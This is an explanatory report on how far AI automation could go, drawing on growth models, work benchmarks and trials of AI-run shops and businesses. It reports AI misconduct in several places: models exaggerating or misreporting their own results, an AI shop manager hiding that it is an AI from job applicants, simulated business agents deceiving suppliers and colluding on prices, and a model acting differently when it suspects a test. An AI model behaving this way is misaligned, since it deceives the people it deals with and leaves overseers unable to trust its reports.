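*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) describes two ways people could remain necessary. If compute has a ceiling, it is enough that some tasks take a very large amount of compute to automate. If compute grows forever, at least one essential physical task must be impossible to automate with any amount of compute. This is a much stronger requirement, and a task that is merely hard for robots doesn't meet it.

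The critics also note that as incomes rise, spending shifts towards things like healthcare, education and entertainment, so the line between bottleneck and supplementary work may move. They add that people may value work as a way to learn or create, in which case a fully automated economy would fail to supply something they want. Thompson and colleagues warn that the owners of AI could gain overwhelming political power. The result that workers receive the value of the compute they save assumes competitive markets, so they might then receive even less.

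### How much difference do a few human tasks make?

The models' predictions differ most for an economy that is almost completely automated. If people keep a few per cent of tasks, their wages could rise with the economy, stay flat or collapse, depending on how essential those tasks are to the rest of the economy.

Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, whose latest references are from 1998, already contained much of this debate. Its model assumes that each job makes the others more valuable. While computers are expensive, they do only a few jobs, and this raises wages, much as a good accounting program makes a salesperson worth more. As computers get cheaper, they take over jobs where the human advantage is larger. Once they do most jobs, a person can earn little more than the cost of a computer that could do the same work, so wages fall about as fast as computer prices. In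 this model, wages can therefore collapse even after machines have raised them for two centuries.

In Hanson's model, which uses numbers he chose to be conservative, the world economy doubles every 16 years before machine intelligence and every 18 months afterwards. Wages could fall below what a person needs to live on. In Restrepo's model, wages level off instead. He assumes constant returns, meaning that each extra unit of compute adds the same output, so a worker who saves one unit of compute always earns the same. Hanson assumes diminishing returns, so each additional machine adds less, and the wage of the person it could replace falls too. In both models, people can still grow rich if they own enough of the machines.

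Hanson then supposes that people insist on human service for some things, perhaps for status, and that this work keeps earning 5% of all income. In that case, wages rise with the economy indefinitely, and growth slows only a little, so that the economy doubles every 27 months. These results depend on people continuing to spend a fixed share of their growing income on human service. If they bought the same number of haircuts and concerts at much the same price as they got richer, that share would shrink towards zero, as in Restrepo's model.

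Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, rank all human tasks by complexity, roughly the amount of compute a machine needs to do them. Over time, machines can do increasingly complex tasks. The outcome depends on whether human tasks have a maximum complexity and on whether investment in machines keeps up with automation.

| Scenario | What machines learn to do | What happens to wages |
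|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining human tasks each year | They rise along with output, which grows about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are up |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | A large share quickly, but never all | They collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

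Wages can collapse before machines can do everything because displaced workers crowd into the remaining tasks. In this model, labour stops being scarce once the share of tasks that machines can do exceeds capital's share of all inputs. If there are ten units of capital for every unit of labour, that happens when machines can do more than ten-elevenths of tasks, or about 91%. In one simulation with these proportions, total wages rise until machines can do about 83% of tasks and then fall by about 85%, even though some tasks still need a person. In the "bout of automation" scenario, wages recover because continued investment adds machines until labour is scarce again.

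Scarce materials can reverse the good outcomes here as well. In Korinek and Suh's business-as-usual scenario, there are always some tasks that only people can do. But when they add a fixed supply of minerals that earns 10% of income, wages peak after about 10 years and labour stops being scarce after 25, because the fixed supply holds back investment in machines.

The two AGI scenarios assume that human tasks have a maximum complexity because the brain's computing power is finite. This seems hard to dispute as a claim about technology. The business-as-usual scenario therefore looks more plausible as a forecast of slow progress, or of a society that refuses to automate some work, than as a claim that machines will never be able to do some tasks.

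Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, make the strongest case that a few human tasks could limit the whole economy's output. They treat every task as a weak link, so total output can never exceed what the scarcest task permits. If machines became infinitely productive at all cognitive work, about a third of the economy, output would rise by less than a fifth because the other two-thirds would still limit it. If tasks could substitute for one another more easily, the same change could more than triple output.

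In the model, long-run outcomes depend heavily on whether people keep even a small share of tasks. If machines eventually do every task, capital ends up with all income and growth explodes. If 3% of tasks always need a person, capital's share falls to zero and growth slows to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, assumed to be 0.5% a year. If the human share of tasks shrinks forever without reaching zero, capital keeps about 37% of income, close to its share today.

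The 3% result depends on Jones and Tonetti's assumption that every task is essential, or a bottleneck in Restrepo's terms. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that may stay human for decades include comforting a patient with dementia, rewiring an old building, running a kindergarten, negotiating a delicate deal and playing professional sport. A shortage of electricians could limit an economy that keeps building data centres, but nothing suggests that machines will never be able to do an electrician's work. Sport may well stay human forever, but it is hard to believe that a shortage of footballers would stop the rest of the economy from growing, or that footballers would end up with nearly all the economy's income. Labour would keep most of the income permanently only if some task were both essential and impossible to automate.

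The weak-link argument is more convincing for the next few decades, because a task can hold back growth for years even if machines eventually take it over. Even when Jones and Tonetti assume that machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth only approaches 10% a year by 2040. The blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) discusses a version of the paper that gives a figure of 13%. It predicts at least 30%, on the grounds that automation will come sooner than the paper assumes. According to *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), disagreement about weak links explains much of the gap between economists' modest forecasts and those of AI researchers.

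AI could endanger people even if economic growth were slow. Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring the dangers sooner, because breaking one link can damage the whole chain. An AI system that excels only at software could help someone attack the financial system long before machines can do most jobs.

Checking what the machines do may be the human task that matters most for control. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues against Restrepo that this checking is the ultimate weak link, because even if AI carries out 99% of the work, the last 1%, essential human oversight, limits growth. If that were right, people would keep both an income and a say. But the argument holds only if the last 1% can't go to machines or disappear, as the check on customs declarations did once errors became rare. Human checking is likely to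 stay a bottleneck only where laws, insurers or customers require it. Elsewhere, dropping human checks may let the economy grow faster.

### Work that people reserve for people

People might keep some tasks because they want a human to do them, however good the machines become. In chess, the usual example, computers have been better than the world champion for decades, yet people still play each other and watch human players. The same may be true of live music, handmade furniture or a priest's blessing, where part of the value comes from who does the work.

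Korinek and Suh call such work "nostalgic jobs". Korinek lists several reasons why it might last: people want authentic human contact, they identify with human athletes and performers, and many religions require a human being for certain acts. He also thinks people may be needed to judge whether AI systems behave in line with human values, since the standard is what people want. He expects other protections for human jobs to be temporary, including lack of trust in machines, skills that nobody has written down, and the time needed to build and install the equipment.

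Restrepo is more doubtful about how much people value being served by a human. He asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if an AI system matched the best therapists, knew the patient perfectly and was available at any hour. High enough quality might overcome most people's preference for a person, at least in services they buy for the results. It would have less effect in activities like sprinting, where people want to watch humans compete even if a robot could run faster.

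Moral objections to automation differ from tastes. Someone may prefer a human barista but believe that only a human being should sentence a prisoner or decide to fire a weapon. Improvements in AI will weaken that moral objection if the reason for it is that people make better decisions, but not if the reason is that one person owes it to another to take responsibility for such a decision.

The work that people reserve for humans on moral or legal grounds matters more for human control than the work they reserve because they prefer a human, since it includes some of the decisions about how governments and companies are run. Korinek notes that the law currently requires judges, legislators and company officers to be human, but he expects some jurisdictions to allow AI company officers for the sake of efficiency. A legal requirement can also be met by people who are still employed but no longer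 decide anything. Korinek describes professionals who serve as a "human veneer", passing on an AI system's diagnosis or advice because adding their own judgement would often make it worse.

Reserving work for people can also protect wages, but it reduces output. Korinek and Suh simulate a government that limits automation in their 20-year AGI scenario to make wages grow as fast as possible. The government doesn't need to intervene until year 14. After that, wages keep rising instead of collapsing. The economy loses little output at first, but eventually it gives up almost all of the output it could have had.

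The loss is so large because every task in their model holds back the others. Keeping only supplementary work human would lose far less. Restrepo classifies the courts as supplementary, but not energy, security or decision making in general. A rule keeping people in charge of those could slow growth for as long as it lasted, and countries without such a rule might grow faster.

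## How much paid work can AI and robots do now?

Economists' models of full automation start with machines that can do any task. Current AI systems can't, and how close they seem depends heavily on the test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in autumn 2026, reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. But when Epoch tried the model on some of the group's own office work, such as designing a graphic, none of the results was usable without changes.

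An economic task is finished only when whoever is paying accepts the result. Tests built from real work therefore give better evidence of whether AI can do most economic tasks than mathematics problems do. Only a few good tests of this kind exist, and they are expensive because someone usually has to inspect each piece of work.

### Freelance projects

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built a test mainly from projects that freelancers had already completed for paying clients. The researchers, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, recruited 358 freelancers through the platform Upwork, collected 550 projects and ended up with 240. Each project has the client's brief, the files needed to do the work, and what the professional delivered. The work includes animated adverts, architectural plans and data analysis. The median project took a person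 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the longest took more than 100 hours.

An AI agent receives the same brief and files as the professional. Human evaluators compare the two pieces of work and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. The researchers first tried scoring each project against a detailed checklist, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional.

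In October 2025 the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%. Anthropic's Fable 5 now has the highest published rate, 15.8% (38 of 240 projects), according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. An earlier figure of 16.1% covered only 218 projects because US export controls had interrupted testing, as the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 explained in *AI打工大排行* (2026). Anthropic has since released two newer versions of Fable, so the best current models would probably score higher.

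Better models account for only part of the rise, because the set-up also improved. The first agents could spend up to $30 on each project. Fable 5 could spend $150 and work for 24 hours on a computer with more than 30 professional programs. It also had help from a second AI agent, which inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision. The 15.8% still isn't misleading, since a firm that wanted the work done would also use the best set-up it could afford.

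Even with a 15.8% success rate, using AI first on every project might lose money. If a client let Fable 5 attempt each project and hired a freelancer whenever it failed, the client would save about $100 in freelancer fees per attempt, assuming the successful projects were priced near the mean of $633. But an attempt could cost up to $150, and someone would still have to check the result. The client would do better to give the agent only the kinds of work it is good at. In the early results of Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, AI did well mostly at audio editing, image generation, report writing and finding data.

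The index could understate what AI can do, because it compares each agent's work with professional work that had already passed several rounds of review. A second freelancer might not always match that work either. The choice of projects could bias the score in either direction. Mazeika and colleagues left out back-end programming, where AI is strong, because evaluators couldn't easily inspect it. They also left out physical work and anything that requires talking to the client, such as tutoring, and those might well be harder for AI.

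### Why AI graders overrated newer models

Paying people to inspect 240 projects is slow, so the Center for AI Safety tried using an AI agent as the judge. The researchers adjusted the agent's strictness until it passed about 3% of the work from four older systems, as human evaluators had. It then passed more than twice as much of the work from two newer models as human evaluators did: 17.9% versus 6.3% for GPT-5.5, and 18.8% versus 8.3% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8. It still ranked the models in roughly the right order.

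The Center for AI Safety attributes the error to the judge's limited skill with professional software. In one project, a client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture, but made it with an image generator instead of rendering it from its 3D model, which was crude and misshapen. A person who opened the 3D model would notice its flaws at once, but a judge that can't reliably operate the software sees only the picture.

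This probably also explains why the calibration stopped working, since a judge that looks only at the surface of the work makes more mistakes as that surface improves. In the first round of tests, evaluators found that 46% of the failed projects were of poor quality, often childlike, and 36% were incomplete. A judge doesn't need much skill to reject a childish drawing or a video that stops halfway through. Fable 5's failures are subtler. Its engagement ring design looked far better than earlier attempts, but the prongs holding the stone were too crude for professional work.

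The same weakness would affect a firm that used one AI system to check another. The checker could seem reliable for a year, then start to miss errors after the firm upgraded the model being checked, because the new model's mistakes looked more like good work. Even so, the inspecting agent did improve the work in these tests.

### Ordinary work at a research group

Freelance projects are self-contained, but most employees rely on a great deal of knowledge that nobody puts in a brief. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI models five kinds of work that Epoch's staff do regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects. They scored the results against the requirements Epoch would apply to an employee, so a score of 100% would mean Epoch could hand the task over to AI.

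In October the top-scoring models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues say that if an employee had submitted any of this work, Epoch would have rejected it or sent it back. In November, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two newest, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Again, none met the standard for employees.

The models did well on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, and worse when they had to use judgement or pick up a pattern from examples. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphics to work from but still produced a chart so crowded that it was hard to read. GPT-6 Astra made a more serious mistake in a pilot experiment on other AI models. It set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then reported those failures as a key finding about those models'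 abilities, which could have misled anyone who read only the report.

The results also understate how much of Epoch's work AI can do. Hong and colleagues removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Dropping tasks as soon as AI can do them makes AI look less capable than it is. The change this year is clearer from a comparison with February, when an Epoch researcher tried to automate his own job and AI failed every task.

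### The most valuable work

SemiAnalysis's test, *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026), has 206 tasks in 11 fields and covers only fields where the best AI is worth its price. SemiAnalysis developed the tasks with 14 specialist companies and made them very hard. When the test came out at the start of November, the best model scored 12%, and almost every model scored zero in finance and law. By 26 November, Kan and colleagues reported scores of 19.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 16.4% for Fable 5.2.

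These low scores partly reflect the choice of tasks. The designers wanted a test that would still distinguish between the best models as they improved, so they looked for problems that current models usually fail. A score of 19% doesn't mean that AI can do 19% of a lawyer's or a chip designer's work, because an ordinary week in either job also includes many easier tasks.

Some of the failures occur because OpenAI and Anthropic build in filters that block certain requests in cybersecurity, biology and AI alignment, and a blocked request counts as a failed task. That scoring is fair for a customer who needs the work done, but it means the results depend on what the companies allow as well as what the AI can do.

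### Research tasks inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often AI agents complete real tasks that the company's researchers give them, and groups the tasks by how long a person would need. For tasks of two to four hours, the share that agents completed without anyone stepping in rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

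Part of the rise may have come from researchers getting better at choosing tasks that agents can do. The researchers decide what to delegate, and The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that the mix of tasks changed. Better choices would make agents more useful without making them more capable.

OpenAI's results also depend on how it counts successes. In an earlier report from September, OpenAI used an AI classifier to decide whether a task had succeeded and left out cases where the outcome was uncertain. The classifier might overrate newer models as well, though whether a program runs is usually clearer evidence than a picture of a bathroom. The September report also found that a person had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

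Other measures make the same work look more automated than the success rates do. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, reports OpenAI's figure that its agents do three days of work for every day worked by its human researchers. That figure counts running time, so eight hours that an agent spends pursuing a bad idea count as a day's work. By October the figure had risen to 5.7 days. Anthropic's measure is harder to raise by running more agents. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad instruction, with a person supervising.

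People still make most of the decisions about the direction of this work. OpenAI found that high-level planning made up only a tiny part of agents' output, and that its staff still set priorities and decide which results to pursue. In interviews, researchers criticised the agents' judgement. They said the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra came from people, but that AI had helped produce important insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had no confidence of continuing to have better ideas than AI.

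A controlled test of original research found a larger gap. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Epoch AI (2026) asked two models to invent an AI training method as good as one that people had recently developed and the models hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both exaggerated their results in their reports. Two newer models did better without fully solving the problem, but they already knew about the human method, so their results are weaker evidence about whether AI can invent such a method.

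### Why the scores differ so much

| Test | What counts as success | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | A client would accept the whole project | 15.8% |
| GDPx | Solving very hard tasks, with no partial credit in law and finance | 19.3% |
| OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks | The agent finishes without help | 46% |
| Epoch's office work | Share of the requirements met | 65% |
| FrontierMath, hardest tier | A correct answer | 98% |

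**Partial credit** explains much of the range. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* scores the same attempts at 122 professional tasks with and without partial credit. The leading model, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, earned 77.4% with partial credit but passed 45.9% of the tasks.

A simple calculation shows how large the gap can become. Suppose a task has ten requirements, the client insists on all of them, and the chance of meeting each one doesn't depend on whether the others are met.

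| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of meeting all ten |
|---|---|
| 65% | 1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Real requirements aren't independent, since a model that understands a task well tends to meet most of them. But the pattern helps explain how AI can meet two-thirds of Epoch's requirements without completing any task. It also suggests that AI could seem unable to finish anything for a long time, then improve quickly. In this example, raising the success rate on each requirement from 65% to 80% barely changes the share of work a client would accept, while raising it from 80% to 95% increases that share from about a tenth to more than half.

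**Task length** is only a partial guide to what AI can do. OpenAI's agents succeed less often at longer research tasks, but on the Remote Labor Index, AI's success rate doesn't fall as projects take humans longer. AI can produce digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, yet it still fails at some work that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing a piece of music or testing a fast-moving video game.

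Results for an older model, GPT-5.2, are also evidence against task length as the main explanation. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* reports that the model matched industry experts on GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks that take an expert seven hours on average. On the Remote Labor Index, where the median project isn't much longer, it completed 2.5%. The kind of work is a more likely reason. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval as covering tasks that many professions share, such as writing and searching the web, whereas the projects in their Remote Labor Index also require videos, 3D models and other files made with specialised software.

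**Missing context** was probably a large part of the difficulty at Epoch, where a good chart has to follow a house style that nobody has fully written down. Missing context can't explain most failures on the Remote Labor Index, because the researchers checked that each brief and its files contained enough information to do the job. Some other tests mix the relevant information with distractions. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* describes one, APEX-Agents, which places the model in a simulated office for bankers, consultants or lawyers, with many files it doesn't need. But about 90% of its tasks require only a written answer, so it barely tests whether AI can produce other kinds of work.

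**Failure is easier to notice** in mathematics than in ordinary work, and this may be the most important difference between them. A program can check many mathematical answers, and a coding agent can run its code and see an error message. Developers can use these results to train a model, and the model can use them to correct itself. No error message appears when a chart is confusing. The Center for AI Safety found that agents are too optimistic about their own work and rarely criticise it, which is why adding an agent to inspect the work helped.

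The tasks that firms give to AI first may be a poor guide to what it does best. Evaluators count every failure they find in a test, but firms learn only of the failures that someone notices. So firms may give AI tasks that it does badly if the faults are hard to see, and keep people in jobs where AI does better but its mistakes are embarrassing.

### Physical work

Robots now do some physical work well, mostly in places people have arranged for them. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Google DeepMind, 2026) reports a trial in which a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. If that rate applies to each part, the robot would fail on 40 of every thousand parts. That could be acceptable if a nearby worker can fix each failure in a few seconds, but not if each failure stops the line.

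General-purpose language models can also control a robot, though less reliably. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) had models control a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model could practise a task five times, keeping only the notes and code it wrote, and then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts. A simulation leaves out much of what goes wrong with real machines, but the result is impressive after so little practice and suggests that progress in language models could carry over to robots.

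Driverless cars have the longest record outside controlled settings. Waymo, the largest American operator, analysed more than 270 million miles that its cars had driven up to June 2026. It found that they had 82% fewer crashes causing injury than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). In the places where Waymo operates, its cars appear to be clearly safer than human drivers.

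On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several drove into a stretch closed for construction and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt and no cars collided. After the ban, Waymo suspended driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year, but kept running on city streets.

Because Waymo's cars share their software, a situation that one car can't handle may also cause others to fail, and an average over 270 million miles is weak evidence of how they handle situations they have rarely met. The incident also shows that people could still withdraw the cars' permission to operate, and could do so without much disruption because there were other ways to travel.

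### Most work has no good test

Together, these tests cover only a small part of the economy. Mercor, a company that supplies AI developers with experts and builds its own benchmarks, compared 29 tests with a US government list of occupations and their tasks. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* counts a task as covered if at least five test questions resemble it. Even by this low standard, the tests cover about 5% of tasks (924 of 18,797), and 208 of 923 occupations have at least one covered task. Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage.

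Test coverage is best where AI developers already look for customers. The tests cover 29 of 36 occupations in computing and mathematics, but only 12 of 89 among healthcare practitioners and 9 of 62 in education and libraries. Coverage can also be very uneven within one industry. The tests include many of lawyers' tasks but hardly any of those done by legal secretaries or court clerks, whose work looks about as suitable for AI.

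The 90% figure probably exaggerates the gap. Mercor says its list of tests is incomplete, and it left out tests that AI has already mastered, so some of the work AI does best looks untested. It also included only tests in which an agent does a task, not those that just ask for an answer or advice. But a longer list would have to be very different to change the main conclusion. For most kinds of work, nobody has good evidence of how well AI would do, so testing gives little direct support to claims that it can do most jobs or to claims that it can't.

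Even in well-tested occupations, the tests leave out much of the job. The government list gives 22 tasks for lawyers, and a model that scores well on drafting contracts may be unable to present evidence in court or supervise an assistant. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, comes close to calling Anthropic's newest model an AGI, but only under a definition limited to intellectual work on a computer. He points out that in most jobs, using a computer is only one of many tasks.

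But a job can still be automated when AI or robots can't do every part of it, because a firm can often rearrange the work. For example, a taxi driver may help passengers with their luggage. Waymo's driverless cars provide more than half a million rides a week without doing this, because passengers carry their own bags.

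## Can AI systems manage a company?

Many of the decisions that steer the economy belong to managers. Management has at least five parts: allocating money, setting strategy, hiring and supervising people, dealing with outsiders such as suppliers and regulators, and answering for the results. An AI system could do some of these and not others, and a firm can delegate each part to a different degree:

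- AI gives advice and a person decides.
- AI decides, but nothing happens until a person signs off.
- AI decides and acts alone, while people keep the right to replace it.
- The firm has no human owner or officer, so nobody has the right to replace the AI.

In most trials of "AI-run" companies so far, people have approved the important decisions or stepped in when things went wrong, although news stories usually suggest that AI decides alone.

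### The trials and what they earned

Much of the public evidence comes from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems for safety. Its best-known trial began in 2025, when Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop for Anthropic's staff in an office lunchroom for about a month (Anthropic, *Project Vend*, 2025). The shop lost money, partly because employees persuaded the model to sell them tungsten cubes far below cost. In the second phase, newer models ran shops in San Francisco, New York and London, and by the end few weeks showed a loss (Anthropic, *Project Vend: Phase two*, 2025).

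Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* simulates the same kind of business. A model starts with $500 and has a year to make as much money as it can from one vending machine. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and restocks. Some suppliers try to cheat it and others go bankrupt. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had the highest average balance after a year, at $15,515.

Andon Market is a real shop with human staff. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, Andon Labs signed a three-year lease in San Francisco and gave $100,000, a corporate card and an instruction to make a profit to Luna, an agent that runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6. A reporter who visited about five months after the shop opened found that $60,000 was left, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

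The newest trial, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, asks models to think up real online businesses and run them. Three of the best current models each started five businesses, with $1,000 for each and no human help. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all 15 lost money in the first 77 hours.

| Trial | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Project Vend, first phase | About a month | A loss |
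| Project Vend, second phase | Several months | Few loss-making weeks by the end |
| Vending-Bench 2 (simulated) | One simulated year | $500 became $15,515 for the best model |
| Andon Market | About five months | $100,000 fell to $60,000 |
| Make Me a Million-Bench | 77 hours | 15 losses out of 15 |

The losses are weaker evidence against AI managers than they seem. Many new shops lose money in their first months, and nobody ran a similar shop with a human manager for comparison. The 77-hour trial was also far too short to judge a new business. But the model that came first in it, GPT-6.2 Astra, made no sales and lost an average of $89 per business, which is worse than leaving the money in the bank.

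The results also depend on the model used. Luna runs on a model well behind the best ones available in late 2026, and the trial that used the best models was the shortest. In September Andon Labs opened Pion, the platform behind its real-world businesses, to a waiting list of other organisations. That could produce longer trials in more industries, but so far it is only an announcement.

### Money and strategy

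AI has improved most at routine decisions about money. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) concluded that the company's agents were not ready to manage businesses by themselves, and none had made a meaningful profit even with regular human help. The best score on Vending-Bench 2 has since risen by an average of about $820 a month. Andon Labs estimates that a good strategy would earn about $63,000 in the benchmark's simulated year, four times GPT-6 Astra's score.

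Part of the improvement in Project Vend came from people who designed better procedures. In the first phase, Claudius answered requests with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. In the second, its instructions made it research both before answering. Prices went up and waits got longer, but the quotes were realistic. Anthropic counts this among its most effective changes and says it was reminded that bureaucracy is useful.

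To stop Claudius from giving things away, Anthropic gave it a chief executive, a second AI agent called Seymour Cash, but this helped less. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. On some nights the two agents exchanged messages for hours about "eternal transcendence".

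Strategy is harder to test, since a good strategic decision can take years to show results. In the 77-hour trial, the models chose their own businesses, and one group of five businesses, which included Santa Picked Up and Same Day Funeral Programs, made 11 sales and lost $1,013 in total. Vending-Bench 2 leaves out the most important strategic choice, because the model can't switch from vending machines to a better business.

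### Hiring and supervising people

AI agents can already carry out the steps of hiring. Fortune (2026) reports that at a café Andon Labs also runs, an agent advertised for a barista, screened applicants, interviewed them by phone and made offers. It is less clear how good agents' hiring decisions are. Luna offered some applicants jobs at Andon Market after a single call of five to 15 minutes. When applicants didn't ask whether it was an AI, it didn't always tell them, on the grounds that disclosing this would put off good candidates.

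Luna did worse at supervising the staff. It wrote an attendance policy but lost track of it because the staff handbook had "disappeared" from its working memory, according to Employment Practices Solutions' *What Happens When AI is in Charge?* (2026), which summarizes a report by *Time*. Luna told employees not to worry about being late, and one of them was late for 17 of 23 shifts.

People played a large part in the dismissal that made Luna known in August as the AI that fired a human. An Andon Labs employee asked Luna to find the handbook, told it about warnings the worker had already received, and asked it to consider whether the worker was the right fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, which people at Andon Labs reviewed and carried out. Andon Labs called its own prompting a "leading question". An ordinary employer could also steer an AI system towards a decision but be less open about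 it, presenting the decision as the system's own.

The shop's clerk, Felix Carson, calls Luna a "decent manager" and likes its flexibility about time off. He also told *IEEE Spectrum*, as quoted by Slashdot, that it's almost as if he runs the store alongside "an AI that has a checklist". He sometimes ignores Luna's instructions, for example when they would leave the shop floor unattended. Luna has repeatedly mistaken an electrical cover for a loose coaster in photographs and asked him to remove it. AI can appear to run a business while junior employees supply much of the judgement.

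### Dealing with outsiders

In the real shops, the agents trusted people too much. One Anthropic employee persuaded Claudius, without evidence, that a whole department had voted to name the chief executive "Big Dawg". Claudius then announced that a human colleague had been elected to the post, and the people running the experiment had to reinstate Cash. Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* got a version of the shop to give away its entire stock.

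In the simulation, by contrast, all three models in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) deceived their suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories to bargain with, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 had a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. In an earlier contest between three other models, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its competitors and soon undercut it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). A human manager who did these things could face lawsuits or, for fixing prices, prison. Vending-Bench counts only the final bank balance, so a model that scores well may still be one that no sensible company would employ as a manager.

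The instructions explain some of the difference. Anthropic attributes its AI shopkeepers' leniency to training that rewards helpfulness, whereas models in the simulation are told that only their bank balance matters. Newer models may also recognise when they are being tested. Claude Fable 5.2 came only 12th on Vending-Bench 2, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). It recalled details from a paper about the test, assumed a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap, and placed orders too small to earn wholesale prices. If models behave differently when they suspect a test, their honesty and earnings in a simulation may not show how they would behave in a real company.

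### Would a human chief executive slow the firm down?

Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, expects AI to run companies completely in future despite these results. Competition is one reason to think he could be right. The economist Jakub Growiec argues that if a firm automates everything except its chief executive, that person becomes the slowest part of the firm, perhaps by orders of magnitude. A competitor that automates its chief executive as well may then push the firm out of the market. Growiec concludes that automating all tasks would amount to an AI takeover, because those tasks include strategic and political decisions.

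How much a human executive slows a firm depends on what else the firm has to wait for. Suppose a product launch takes 60 days of staff work and 10 days of executive decisions, and AI works 100 times as fast as people. In one firm, the launch also needs 30 days from outsiders, such as a regulator and a builder, whom AI can't speed up.

| Who does the work | Launch that needs outsiders | Launch that doesn't |
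|---|---|---|
| People do everything | 100 days | 70 days |
| AI replaces the staff | 40.6 days | 10.6 days |
| AI also replaces the executives | 30.7 days | 0.7 days |

Replacing the executives saves the first firm about a quarter of its remaining time, but makes the second firm 15 times as fast. So Growiec's argument is strongest for businesses such as online advertising or software, and weaker for a firm that builds power stations. It would become stronger for all firms if suppliers and regulators automated too, because firms would then spend less time waiting for them.

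A human executive can also write policies instead of approving each launch. If she spends ten days on a policy that covers the next hundred launches, she adds only 0.1 days to each. Competition puts much more pressure on companies to drop individual approvals than to give up human control over their goals. But the more decisions each policy covers, the less she knows about each one and the more gaps the AI has to fill.

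Some executive decisions gain little from speed in any case:

| Decision | What mainly limits it |
|---|---|
| Setting prices, buying adverts, moving stock | Speed |
| Building a factory, entering a new country | Construction time and the cost of a mistake |
| Raising money, settling a strike, agreeing a merger | Trust and negotiation |
| Certifying accounts, accepting blame | Liability |

If a proposed factory will earn $100 million a year, an extra week of board deliberation before building it costs about $2 million. If that week gives the board a 1% chance of catching a $500 million mistake that the AI missed, it saves $5 million on average, so the delay is worthwhile. Once the board no longer catches mistakes that the AI misses, the extra week wastes $2 million, however large the investment.

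Lack of trust is a less permanent barrier to AI management than legal liability. Investors may come to trust an AI manager with a good record, and the other side in a negotiation may also be using an AI system. Removing the liability barrier would require changing the law. In the United States, for example, the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company must personally certify its financial reports.

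None of the trials so far has tested Growiec's argument, because human slowness didn't hold the businesses back. At Andon Market, the AI, Luna, caused the delays. Customers had to pick up a telephone and order through Luna, although the clerk could have sold them a drink faster. Two visiting doctors found Luna offline and spent about two weeks arranging by email to buy two mugs, which arrived broken.

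### Companies made of copies

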